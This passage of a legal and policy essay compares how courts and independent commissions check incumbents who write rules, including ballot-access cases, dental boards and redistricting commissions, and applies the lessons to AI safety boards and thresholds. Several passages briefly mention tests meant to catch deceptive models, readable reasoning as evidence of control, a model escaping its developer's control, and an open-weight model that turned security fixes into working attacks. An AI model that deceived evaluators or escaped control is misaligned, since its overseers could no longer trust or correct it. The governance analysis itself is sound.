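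*Baker* left open how equal districts had to be. Two years later, *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) required both houses of a state legislature to have districts with roughly equal populations. Alabama was still using districts based on the 1900 census, and about a quarter of its people could elect a majority in either house. Alabama voters could not propose laws, so only the legislators who benefited from the old districts could redraw them.

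The Court also applied this rule where there was no lockup. On the same day, it struck down Colorado's unequal senate districts, although the state's voters had approved them by nearly two to one. The majority reasoned that voters cannot give up another person's right to an equal vote. Judges could enforce the rule by counting people, and within a few years almost every state had redrawn its districts. But counting people does not detect other kinds of lockup, such as a map with equally populated districts and a safe seat for every incumbent.

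### New parties and late candidates

In January 1968 supporters of George Wallace, a former governor of Alabama, formed a party in Ohio to back him for president. Ohio required a new party to collect 433,100 signatures, equal to 15 per cent of the votes in the last election for governor. The party collected more than 450,000 in six months but missed the 7 February deadline. The Democrats and Republicans needed no signatures, because any party that won 10 per cent of the vote for governor kept its place on the ballot.

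In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968), the majority examined each of Ohio's reasons for its ballot laws and ordered the state to keep Wallace on the ballot. Ohio said it was promoting a two-party system, but Justice Hugo Black replied that its laws protected two particular parties. Ohio also warned that a long list of parties would confuse voters. Black answered that 42 states required signatures from no more than 1 per cent of voters and had no significant trouble. His replies address two of the five questions in the test for AI rules, whether a rule serves its stated aim and whether a milder one would do as well.

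The U.S. Supreme Court has let states ask newcomers to show support. In *Jenness v. Fortson* (1971), it upheld a Georgia rule that required independents to collect signatures from 5 per cent of voters, because it found that Georgia's system as a whole did not freeze the political status quo.

John Anderson, a Republican congressman, announced an independent campaign for president on 24 April 1980. Ohio's deadline for independents had passed on 20 March, 229 days before the election. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983) struck down the deadline and set out the steps a judge should follow in such cases:

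1. Determine what kind of injury the rule does to the rights of voters and candidates, and how serious it is.
2. Identify the precise reasons the state gives for the rule.
3. Decide whether those reasons are legitimate and strong, and whether they make the burden necessary.
4. Weigh the injury against the reasons.

Ohio said the early deadline gave voters time to learn about the candidates, but the majority did not believe that this took seven months. Ohio also wanted political stability. The majority concluded that in practice this meant protecting the existing parties from competition, which conflicts with the First Amendment.

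In *Burdick v. Takushi* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the standards it later used in *Timmons*, under which a rule needs a compelling reason only if it imposes a severe burden. The first step, judging how severe the burden is, therefore became largely decisive. Alan Burdick, a Honolulu voter, wanted to write in a name because only one candidate had filed for his district's seat in the state house, but Hawaii did not count write-in votes. The majority thought this burden was slight because candidates could easily get on the primary ballot, in some cases with only 15 signatures.

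Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent considered how the rule worked alongside Hawaii's other election rules. A third of the state's legislative races in 1986 had only one candidate. A voter who wanted to support an independent in the primary could not also vote in the Democratic primary, which decided many of the offices. Several light burdens can therefore add up to a severe one. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it had to hire an evaluator within 90 days when every licensed evaluator was busy.

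Federal courts have since weakened the test. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *State Constitutional Standards for Adjudicating Challenges to Restrictive Voting Laws* reports that they often skip the weighing when a burden is not severe and ask only whether the rule is rational. Proof of a selfish motive may not help the challenger. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), the lead opinion accepted that some Indiana legislators may have had partisan reasons for requiring voters to show photo identification, but upheld the law because it applied to everyone and had valid neutral justifications.

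### Donation limits that protect officeholders

In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a limit on campaign donations for the first time. The Vermont law capped donations to each candidate at $200 to $400, depending on the office, for the primary and general election combined. The limits applied equally to officeholders and their challengers.

Justice Breyer first looked for "danger signs" that Vermont's limits would stop challengers from running effective campaigns. He found several. For example, the limits were lower than most states', restricted political parties as tightly as individuals, and did not rise with inflation. He then examined the evidence himself to see whether the limits were out of proportion to their purpose. A judge could use the same method for a safety rule that applied to every AI developer but was much harder for newcomers to meet.

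Only two justices joined Breyer's opinion, one of them in part. Three others agreed with the result because they were more hostile to donation limits generally. The Cato Institute's *Breyer's Gambit* warned that judges could also use his reasoning to expand government power, for example by requiring taxpayers to fund challengers' campaigns.

### The Court steps back

New York's political parties choose their candidates for the state's main trial court at conventions of delegates. Margarita López Torres, a judge in Brooklyn, said local Democratic leaders had blocked her nomination because she refused to hire people they recommended. In a Democratic area like Brooklyn, the Democratic nomination usually decided the election. To win the nomination without the leaders' support, she would have had to recruit her own delegates and get them elected in many districts.

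Two lower courts ruled for López Torres, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *New York State Board of Elections v. López Torres* (2008). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that legislators should decide what counts as a fair chance of winning a nomination. He added that one party may dominate an area because voters there like that party. His reasoning is close to Lowenstein and Hasen's objection that nobody has a neutral measure of how much competition there should be.

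In 2016 a Republican leader in North Carolina's legislature said publicly that he had proposed a congressional map with ten Republican districts and three Democratic ones because he did not think it was possible to draw one with eleven and two. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal judges could not hear challenges to such maps. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives no standard for how many seats each party should have, and suggested that voters turn to Congress or state law. Justice Elena Kagan objected that politicians who benefit from a map are unlikely to change it. Issacharoff makes a similar point about Frankfurter's advice in 1946.

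### Germany's minimum vote shares

*The Constitutionalization of Democratic Politics* (Pildes, 2004) describes how judges in other countries also review the rules of political competition. In 1992, for example, Australia's High Court struck down a ban on paid political broadcasts during elections. The law offered free airtime instead, but reserved 90 per cent of it for parties already in parliament.

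Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has explained why rules that protect incumbents deserve strict review. The Bundestag, the national parliament, had required German parties to win at least 5 per cent of the vote to get seats in the European Parliament. The court struck down this threshold in November 2011 by five votes to three. It reasoned that a parliamentary majority has a stake in the election laws it writes, and may care more about keeping power than about the public good.

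The judges then asked what the threshold was for. They accepted a threshold in national elections because the Bundestag has to choose and support a government, and many small parties could make this impossible. The European Parliament does not support a government in that way. It already had members from 162 parties, and would have had 169 without the German threshold.

In 2013 the Bundestag set a 3 per cent threshold for Germany's European Parliament elections, arguing that the European Parliament was becoming more like a national one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found this argument too speculative and struck the new threshold down in February 2014. Seven small parties won one seat each that May. The Bundestag had to produce evidence of a specific harm, but did not. The judges did not have to show that any legislator had acted in bad faith or say how many parties would be ideal.

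The larger parties later pursued a threshold through European Union law. In 2018, EU governments agreed on a rule that would require large countries to use a threshold of at least 2 per cent once every member state had approved it. The Bundestag approved the rule in 2023, and the court dismissed challenges to that approval the next year.

### Glasses and caskets

Judges are far more lenient with economic rules. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court struck down many of them, including a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours a week. Critics accused the justices of forcing their own economic views on the country, and from 1937 the Court largely stopped striking down such rules. *Carolene Products* (1938), the milk case whose footnote inspired Ely, was part of this change.

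In the 1950s an Oklahoma optician could make a new lens by measuring the pieces of a broken one. A state law banned this unless the customer had a prescription from an eye doctor or an optometrist, both of whom stood to gain business. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the law might be wasteful in many cases, but that weighing its benefits and drawbacks was up to the legislature. He supposed that legislators might have decided that customers needed a prescription often enough to justify always requiring one, and did not ask whether they actually had. Later decisions allowed governments to defend economic laws with reasonable guesses and no evidence.

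Federal appeals courts disagree about whether protecting an industry is a good enough reason for a law. Several states allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. A pastor in Tennessee who sold caskets challenged that state's law, and in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002) an appeals court struck it down because it did nothing except shield funeral directors from competition. In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), another appeals court upheld a similar Oklahoma law. It said that states favour local industries all the time and that the Constitution does not generally forbid this.

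In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a third court sided with Benedictine monks in Louisiana who sold plain wooden caskets. The state said it was protecting consumers and public health, but it set no standards for caskets and did not require people to be buried in one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The monks won because the facts did not support any of the state's reasons. Courts usually uphold a law when the state has a more plausible reason, even if they reject protectionism as a justification. In *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022), the court that had ruled for the Tennessee pastor upheld Kentucky's certificate-of-need rule for home nursing agencies. Two men who wanted to serve Nepali-speaking patients in Louisville had challenged it. The judges doubted that the rule was wise but thought Kentucky could rationally have adopted it.

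### Dentists who policed their competitors

An exclusion is easier to challenge when the incumbents enforce it themselves. Dentists in North Carolina began to whiten teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental licences were doing it at lower prices. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about those prices. Six of the board's eight members were licensed dentists elected by other licensed dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, but an independent state commission would have reviewed it.

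The Federal Trade Commission accused the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners of breaking antitrust law. The board replied that it was a state agency, and states are generally free to restrict competition. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). If active competitors control a state board, it is immune from antitrust law only when the state has a clear policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board applies it.

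Under this test, an official who does not compete in the market must review the substance of the board's decision and have the power to change or veto it. An unused power to review is not enough. The test does not depend on the dentists' motives. Kennedy, writing for the majority, noted that professionals may be unable to separate their ethical standards from their financial interests. A test that does not depend on motive is useful for AI, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company wants a rule for safety or for profit.

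Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that judges would struggle to decide which boards an industry had captured. He added that states had been putting dentists on dental boards since before the antitrust laws existed, and that everyone knew the dentists might favour themselves.

### How would an AI rule fare?

Suppose a law lets a company release a frontier model only if it has already run an earlier one for two years without a serious incident. The current leaders qualify, but a new developer never can, because the law bars it from releasing its first model. Suppose also that the new developer's model has passed every test that the leaders' models have passed.

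This rule would probably fail the *Anderson* test because it excludes the newcomer completely, when the government could protect the public by testing the model itself. But *Anderson* protects the rights of voters, candidates and parties, not companies that want to sell software. The strict German approach doesn't fit well either, because legislators who write AI laws are not usually protecting their own seats.

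An American court would therefore start with *Lee Optical*. The government would argue that experienced companies handle accidents better. This is plausible, so the newcomer would probably lose even in a court that had ruled for the casket sellers. A state law that treated local companies better than companies from other states would be easier to challenge, because the Constitution limits that kind of discrimination.

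The newcomer could also argue that the rule restricts its speech, since judges have sometimes treated computer code as speech. If the rule concerned a model's dangerous abilities and not the opinions it expresses, a court would probably require the rule to serve an important purpose and to fit that purpose reasonably closely. The newcomer could then argue that testing its model would serve the same purpose without a ban. This is probably its best constitutional argument, but it is uncertain.

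Antitrust law would not help against the statute itself. Congress can override antitrust law, and the U.S. Supreme Court treats a state's own legislation as exempt. Proof that a leading company drafted the rule in private would not change this. In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a new billboard company accused a South Carolina city of conspiring with an established local company to restrict new billboards. The Court refused to make an exception for conspiracies because almost every regulation helps someone and it did not want judges investigating officials' motives.

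The newcomer would have better chances if somebody other than a legislature had excluded it:

| Who excludes the newcomer | Its best argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Congress or a state legislature | The rule has no rational purpose, or restricts speech | Usually loses |
| A state board run by AI companies | No public official reviewed the decision | The board loses its antitrust immunity |
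| A federal agency | The agency ignored an important alternative or gave poor reasons | Could win, but the agency may try again |

Suppose a state lets a board of AI company employees interpret its safety law, and the board decides that models must reason in readable words. A state official has 60 days to object but never examines the decision. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC, the board would have no immunity from federal antitrust law. A newcomer challenging the decision would still have to prove that it restrained competition unreasonably, and the board could respond that it had banned a dangerous design.

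A body created by Congress, like the one Thomas proposes, falls under different precedents. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, and would not tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in Silver's favour in 1963, partly because no federal agency had the power to review such decisions. Later rulings protected the exchanges where the SEC supervised them. Congress could also grant an AI body explicit immunity.

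Agencies have to explain their rules. In 1981 the US government dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, mainly because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily disconnect. The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. If the Under Secretary for AI Security required AI models to have readable reasoning without considering other evidence of control, a newcomer could cite this decision to challenge the rule.

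Even a successful lawsuit might come too late. North Carolina's dental board sent its first letters in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2015. Wallace and Anderson appeared on the Ohio ballot only because judges ordered it before the final rulings in their cases. An AI developer would need a similar early order, but a judge might hesitate to allow a model's release before deciding whether it was dangerous.

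### Are judges harder to influence than legislators?

Many legal scholars have proposed that judges review laws more strictly when interest groups obtained them. Elhauge, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991), argues that the theory does not support this, in part because nobody can call a group's influence excessive without a view of how much it should have. Suppose landlords persuade a city to repeal rent control. People who think rent control is wasteful will say the repeal ended a special favour to tenants, while supporters of rent control will say the repeal is itself a special favour to landlords. A judge deciding whether the landlords had too much influence would therefore be judging the policy.

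Second, Elhauge argues that organised groups have advantages in court too. They can pay for better lawyers, bring more cases and lobby over who becomes a judge. A favourable ruling also benefits people who did not help to pay for the lawsuit, so a large, scattered group will find a lawsuit as hard to fund as a lobbying campaign.

Finally, judges who are right more often than not can still make outcomes worse. In one of Elhauge's examples, legislators make good decisions 80 per cent of the time and judges 60 per cent. If the judges review 100 laws, they strike down 12 of the 20 bad ones but also 32 of the 80 good ones. The number of good outcomes falls from 80 to 60 (48 good laws kept and 12 bad ones struck down).

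Issacharoff's reason for turning to federal judges is the best reply, at least for elections. When everyone else who could fix a rule owes their job to it, a flawed outsider may be better than none. Elhauge does not rule this out, since he considers only whether interest group theory justifies stricter review.

This reply is weaker for an AI statute, because a compute threshold does not keep members of Congress in office. Stricter review could also help the leading companies. If judges demanded strong evidence for every safety rule, OpenAI or Google could use the same standard to challenge an audit requirement, and either could afford a longer case than a startup could. But unlike the scattered groups Elhauge describes, an excluded developer stands to gain enough from winning that it has a reason to sue alone, as long as its money lasts.

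The dental decision avoids much of Elhauge's first objection, because a judge can count the competitors on a board without deciding how much influence dentists ought to have. Alito's worry still applies to less obvious cases, such as a board member who recently left an AI company and still owns its shares. If Congress creates an industry body for AI, the statute could settle such cases by defining who counts as a competitor. It could also cancel any decision that excludes a developer unless a public official reviews its substance and approves it within 30 days.

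## Have independent commissions kept incumbents from writing the rules?

A court can strike down a self-serving rule, but the same legislators usually write the next one, so many American reformers have tried to take the job away from them. An independent redistricting commission is a public body, with no serving politicians on it, that draws a state's electoral districts. These commissions became more important after *Rucho* closed the federal courts to complaints about partisan maps. Their designers had to decide who picks the members, whom to exclude, what instructions to give the members, how many must agree, and who takes over if they cannot. Anyone designing an independent body to set AI thresholds or approve safety tests would face the same choices.

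### California and Arizona

California voters took the power to draw state legislative districts away from politicians in 2008, and did the same for congressional districts in 2010. The California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2022) reports that the 2010 measure won 61.2 per cent of the vote and that more than 30,000 people applied for the first 14 seats on the commission.

Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019) reproduces California's rules for choosing redistricting commissioners. Three auditors choose 60 finalists: 20 from each of the two largest parties and 20 who belong to neither. The Democratic and Republican leaders in each house may then strike some of the names, but they cannot appoint anyone. A lottery picks eight commissioners from the remaining finalists, and those eight choose the other six.

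| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five from each major party, four others | Two from each major party, plus a chair from neither |
| Who screens applicants | Three state auditors, picked by lottery | The commission that nominates appeal judges |
| Who chooses the members | A lottery picks eight, who choose six more | Legislative leaders pick four, who choose the chair |
| Who cannot serve | Candidates, party officials, lobbyists, legislative staff and large donors from the past ten years, and their close relatives | Officeholders, candidates, party officers and paid lobbyists from the past three years |
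| Votes needed | Nine of 14, including three from each group | Three of five |
| If they deadlock | The state's highest court appoints experts to draw the map | The screening commission appoints the chair, who can break ties |

California also bars commissioners from elected office for ten years after their appointment and from lobbying for five. They may not discuss the maps privately with outsiders. The legislature can change the law on selecting commissioners only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only with wording the commission has proposed.

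Arizona and California both tell commissioners to ignore where incumbents live. California ranks equal population and minority voting rights above keeping cities and communities together, and does not mention competition. Arizona's constitution puts competitive districts last. Commissioners should favour them where this would cause "no significant detriment to the other goals" (Arizona Legislature, *Senate; house of representatives; members; special session upon petition of members*). According to the Morrison Institute (2022), competition had been central to the campaign for Arizona's commission, which 56 per cent of voters approved in 2000.

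Politicians have still found ways to influence these commissions. California's leaders can strike finalists from the pool of commission applicants, and in 2010 they used all 24 of their strikes. According to Common Cause's *Provocative Report on California Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process Raises New Questions*, they removed seven of the 14 Latino finalists in the next round, and a team of university researchers recommended abolishing the strikes. Incumbents can also use the public hearings. ProPublica reported in 2011 that California Democrats had organised groups that posed as local residents and asked the commission for districts that suited Democratic members of Congress.

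In November 2011, Arizona's Republican governor, Jan Brewer, and the state senate removed Colleen Mathis, the independent chair of the state's redistricting commission. The state supreme court reinstated her about two weeks later because the governor had not shown the serious misconduct that the constitution requires for removal. Before the next round of redistricting, critics accused Brewer's successor, Doug Ducey, of leaving Democrats off the separate commission that screens applicants. Protecting commissioners from removal does little to keep a commission independent if incumbents control the list of candidates.

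The legislature also challenged Arizona's commission in court. The US Constitution says that "the Legislature" of each state sets the rules for congressional elections, and Arizona's legislators argued that voters could not give this power to anyone else. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that "the Legislature" covers a state's whole lawmaking process, which in Arizona includes laws that voters pass themselves. Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that the term means the elected body. He argued that a looser reading would have made it unnecessary to amend the Constitution in 1913 to take the choice of US senators away from state legislatures.

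The decision saved commissions that voters had created over their legislators' objections. But only about half the states let citizens propose laws. In the others, incumbents have to agree to give a commission their power to write the rules.

### Do commissions draw better maps?

Under the map that California's legislators drew in 2001, only one of 265 congressional races changed the party holding the seat, although there were large national swings in two of the five elections. Under the commission's first map, seven seats changed party in 2018 alone. Some of the difference comes from a new primary system and changes in where Californians live and how they vote.

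Nelson, in *Independent Redistricting Commissions are Associated with More Competitive Elections*, studied elections to the US House of Representatives from 1982 to 2018. After allowing for differences between states and years, Nelson found that the odds of a competitive election were 2.25 times as high under an independent commission as under a legislature's map. The odds that the incumbent's party would win were 52 per cent lower. Nelson's simpler model, which makes no such allowances, is easier to convert into percentages:

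| Who drew the map | Incumbent's party won | Election was competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 94% | 11% |
| Court | 94% | 14% |
| Commission of politicians or their appointees | 92% | 15% |
| Independent commission | 91% | 18% |

Even the larger estimate, a 52 per cent cut in the odds that the incumbent's party wins, would lower a 94 per cent chance of winning to only about 88 per cent.

Other researchers have found no benefit. In 2018 John Henderson, Brian Hamel and Aaron Goldzimer compared real maps with computer-generated alternatives and concluded that independent commissions protected incumbents about as much as legislatures did. Nelson attributes such results to small samples and to the grouping of different kinds of commission together. The samples are still small, since independent commissions drew only 17 per cent of House districts after the 2010 census.

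Researchers also use computer-generated maps to measure fairness between the parties. They generate many maps that follow a state's legal rules but ignore party, then check whether the real map gives one party more seats than most of them do. Using this method, researchers found that partisan gerrymandering was widespread after the 2020 census but mostly cancelled out across the country, leaving Republicans with about two extra seats. The gerrymandering also made elections less competitive. *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do*, written by political scientists for Good Authority, predicts that abolishing commissions would almost certainly mean fewer fair and competitive elections.

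Commissions probably reduce deliberate favouritism and make elections modestly more competitive. Persily seems too doubtful that a commission would be more neutral than legislators, but he was right that incumbents would keep winning in districts they had not drawn.

### Commissions without the final say

CNN's *A fair maps success story or multi-layered stages of Dante's hell* found that a commission's independence after the 2020 census depended on who had the final say over its maps. In four states the commissions only gave advice. Utah's voters created a commission in 2018, but the legislature made it advisory two years later. In 2021 legislators ignored its maps and split the Democratic area around Salt Lake City among four Republican districts. The courts ruled against the legislature, and a judge imposed a new map in November 2025.

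An advisory commission can work if rejecting its advice is awkward. In Iowa, nonpartisan staff draw the district maps, and legislators must vote yes or no on the first two versions without making substantial changes. They have adopted one of the staff's maps every decade since 1980. In a 2005 article, Christopher Elmendorf recommended a similar arrangement for election law in general. If a commission can force a yes-or-no vote on its own bill, legislators who oppose the reform must reject it publicly, when they might otherwise leave it in committee without a vote.

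Commissions split evenly between the parties often deadlock. New York's ten members, eight of them appointed by legislative leaders, sent the legislature two rival maps in 2022 and could not agree on a replacement. Democratic legislators then drew their own congressional map, which the state's highest court struck down. Virginia's commission, made up of eight legislators and eight citizens, failed to produce any map in 2021. The state's supreme court then appointed two experts, one from each party's nominees, who drew the districts together. Virginia's politicians therefore gained little by refusing to agree, whereas New York's majority had reason to hope that a deadlock would return the job to the legislature.

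Bruce Cain, a political scientist, concluded in a 2012 article that no commission structure removes partisan suspicion, and suggested borrowing New Jersey's approach. If the two parties' appointees there cannot agree, an independent member can choose between their district maps. This gives each party a reason to propose a moderate map, because the independent member would probably reject an extreme one.

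### The redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to redraw their congressional districts before the 2026 elections, without waiting for the next census. Eight states adopted maps from which Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026). None of the eight had a map from an independent commission to set aside. (Ohio has a commission, but politicians sit on it.)

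California's Democrats wanted to respond with their own map, but the state constitution gave the commission the power to draw districts, so they had to ask the voters. In November 2025 about 64 per cent approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map with the legislature's until 2030. The commission will draw the districts again after the next census.

Californians may still support commissions. Suppose two states have ten seats each and evenly divided voters. If both draw fair maps, each party wins ten of the 20 seats. If Republicans redraw one state's districts to win eight seats there, and the other state keeps its fair map, Republicans win 13 in total. The national result can therefore become less fair when only one state gives up gerrymandering.

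Virginia's voters also approved new districts, which could have given Democrats up to four more seats, but the state's supreme court invalidated them. Lieb (2026) reported in *Colorado court rejects November ballot initiatives aimed at redrawing congressional districts* that Colorado's supreme court blocked several ballot measures that would have sidestepped the state's independent commission, because each covered more than one subject. That November, Colorado's voters rejected a measure meant to keep the state out of mid-decade redistricting, according to Stella (2026) in *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions*.

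The new maps achieved less than Republicans had hoped. Two days after the election, ABC News projected in *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) that Republicans would lose more than two-thirds of the 15 Democratic seats they had targeted, while Democrats would win all five of their targets in California. But Rakich (2026) estimated in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* that Republicans still won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats, their most since 2008. Before the vote, the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai told Newsweek that gerrymandering reduces competition even when the party responsible loses seats (Cameron 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*).

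Placing the commissions in state constitutions did not make them permanent, but it forced California politicians to get voters' approval before replacing the state's map. The Texas legislature could replace its map with an ordinary law.

### A citizens' assembly and a closed list

British Columbia went further than California and gave the design of its voting system to ordinary people. The province's Liberals had lost an election despite winning the most votes, then won 77 of 79 seats at the next one, in 2001, with about 58 per cent of the vote. Their leader, Gordon Campbell, kept a promise to set up a citizens' assembly. The organisers drew names at random from the voters' list until they had a man and a woman from each district, then added two Indigenous members. Serving politicians could not take part.

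The 160 members spent much of 2004 learning about voting systems from experts, hearing from the public and debating the options. They voted 146 to seven to recommend a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. It would have made elections more proportional and weakened the parties' control over candidates.

The government had promised a referendum but required 60 per cent support across the province. In 2005 the proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because its overall support was 57.7 per cent. In a second referendum in 2009, it won only 39 per cent. The assembly showed that people with no stake in a complicated subject can learn enough to reach a decision, but politicians still set the level of support that the assembly's proposal needed.

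The US Congress used an independent commission to solve a different problem, which was closing military bases. Most members agreed that the country had too many, but they fought to save the bases in their own states and districts, and few large ones closed for about a decade. A 1990 law created the commission. The Defense Department proposed a list of closures using published criteria, and the commissioners held hearings and changed it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to stop all of them within 45 days.

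Members of Congress could no longer trade votes to remove bases from the closure list one at a time. They could also vote against the list to please voters at home, knowing it would probably survive. Congress never rejected a list, and four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases. But the commission existed only when Congress authorised a new round. After the 2005 round, the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another and Congress refused.

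### How a divided commission protects incumbents

The Federal Election Commission, which has three Republicans and three Democrats, has the opposite default, because a tied vote on whether to investigate a complaint usually ends the case. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that the members had deadlocked on 30 per cent of the substantive votes in enforcement cases closed the previous year, compared with 2.9 per cent in 2006. Republican commissioners disputed that this showed dysfunction, since the four-vote requirement also stops one party from using the commission to punish the other.

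The even split prevents that kind of abuse, but it also protects anyone who benefits from weak enforcement, including officeholders in both parties. When the commission dismisses a complaint after a tie and the complainant sues, courts often defer to the commissioners who voted against acting. Vacancies can also stop the commission from working. President Trump removed its Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, in February 2025, and by May it had too few members to make any formal enforcement decisions.

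An AI board with three members from leading companies and three from safety groups could deadlock in the same way. Suppose the law applies above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and changing the threshold takes four votes. If computing becomes so cheap that many startups cross the threshold, the three company members can keep those startups under the law by withholding their votes. If better algorithms instead let the leading companies build dangerous models below the threshold, the same three members can keep those models outside the law.

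### A body to set AI thresholds and approve tests

An independent body for AI rules should be easier to create than a redistricting commission. Legislators who give up the power to draw districts may lose their seats, but members of Congress do not run AI companies and would lose little personally by delegating the details of a threshold. The leading companies would still lobby over the body's design.

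Congress could not copy California's lottery exactly. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, because the Constitution sets out how officials with significant power to carry out federal law must be appointed. The president would probably have to appoint the heads of an AI body with the Senate's approval. But Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to screen applicants, draw 20 names at random from those who qualify, and publish the list, so that a president who ignored it would have to do so openly. Companies should have no power to strike names, given how California's leaders used theirs.

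California's requirement for agreement between groups would work badly for AI rules. It works when two parties of similar strength both need a map by a fixed date. In AI, an industry veto would let the leading companies preserve any rule that suited them. A nine-member board with no industry seats could decide by simple majority.

An AI safety law could copy Arizona's criteria almost word for word. It could require the board to put safety first, and to favour the option that excludes fewer developers wherever this would do no significant harm to safety. If two tests were equally good at detecting a dangerous model, the board would have to choose the cheaper one, or the one that suited more kinds of model. The board would also have to explain its choice in writing, as California's commission must, so that an excluded developer could challenge the reasoning.

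The board also needs a deadline and a default. If it has not decided within six months whether to change a threshold, its technical staff's proposal could take effect. For a disputed test, it could use New Jersey's method and choose between a version from the current leaders and one from challengers. Each side would have a reason to propose a test that an impartial person could accept. The board should be able to reject both if neither is safe enough.

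The base-closure procedure suits changes to thresholds. Every two years, the board could send Congress a single package of changes to the compute and financial thresholds, which would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it. A leading company could not persuade one senator to add an exemption for its own models. It would have to defeat the whole package, including any changes it wanted. Thresholds could move down as well as up, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, and no single official would have the power to move them. Because a bad change could go unnoticed in a package, the board should publish the evidence for each one.

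The board would not suit urgent decisions. Redistricting commissions draw maps about once every ten years and have months to do it, but an official who learns that a model is escaping its developer's control cannot wait for a public hearing. Emergency orders should therefore stay with the government. The board could review them afterwards and check whether officials had treated small and large developers alike.

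### Where could it find independent experts?

California can exclude anyone with recent political ties because millions of voters remain. Far fewer people can judge whether a test would catch a deceptive model, and many of them have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on their research grants. Recruiting from universities only partly solves this. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

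Very strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave seats empty. In 2007 Congress limited how often the FDA could let experts with financial conflicts sit on its advisory committees, and in 2012 it removed the limit after complaints that the agency was struggling to recruit. An AI board could require members to sell their AI shares and bar anyone who had worked for a covered developer, or received substantial money from one, in the past three years, the same period Arizona uses. A ten-year bar would exclude almost everybody who has worked on a recent frontier model. Members should also have to stay out of the industry for a few years after they leave, so that they can't use their votes to win jobs there. The same rules should cover ties to challengers and to groups that campaign on AI safety.

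British Columbia's approach would make the shortage matter less, because experts would not have to make the decision. Specialists could assess which tests work, while the board decided how to weigh a small gain in safety against excluding a developer. Board members could come from fields that already judge dangerous technology, such as aviation, nuclear power and computer security. Company engineers could still give evidence, but in public, and every witness should have to disclose who pays them. California's commission had no such disclosures to rely on when party operatives appeared before it posing as concerned neighbours.

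The board would need its own technical staff. It could recruit from national laboratories and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already examines unreleased models. It could also borrow academics for a year or two and replace any company funding they gave up. Salaries would have to be far above ordinary government pay, or the best staff would soon leave for the companies they had been writing tests for.

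## Do safeguards against entrenchment make AI less safe?

A board that followed Arizona's rule could easily choose between two equally safe tests. Safety advocates have more reason to worry about rules that trade some protection for openness. Exempting small developers leaves some models untested. A court may need weeks to decide whether an emergency order is fair, and Congress may fail to renew a law that expires. If the safeguards succeed, more companies will compete to build powerful AI, which could make all of them less careful.

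### Exempt developers can build dangerous models

A company a few months behind the leaders can build a model about as dangerous as those the leaders recently had to test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

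The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But open weights also let users keep their data private and let researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights.

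Such models may fall below every threshold now in law. DeepSeek-V3, which another Chinese company released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion units of text and uses 37 billion parameters for each unit. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per unit, its training took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Bommasani and colleagues, citing DeepSeek, warn that exemptions based on general measures of company size may excuse important developers.

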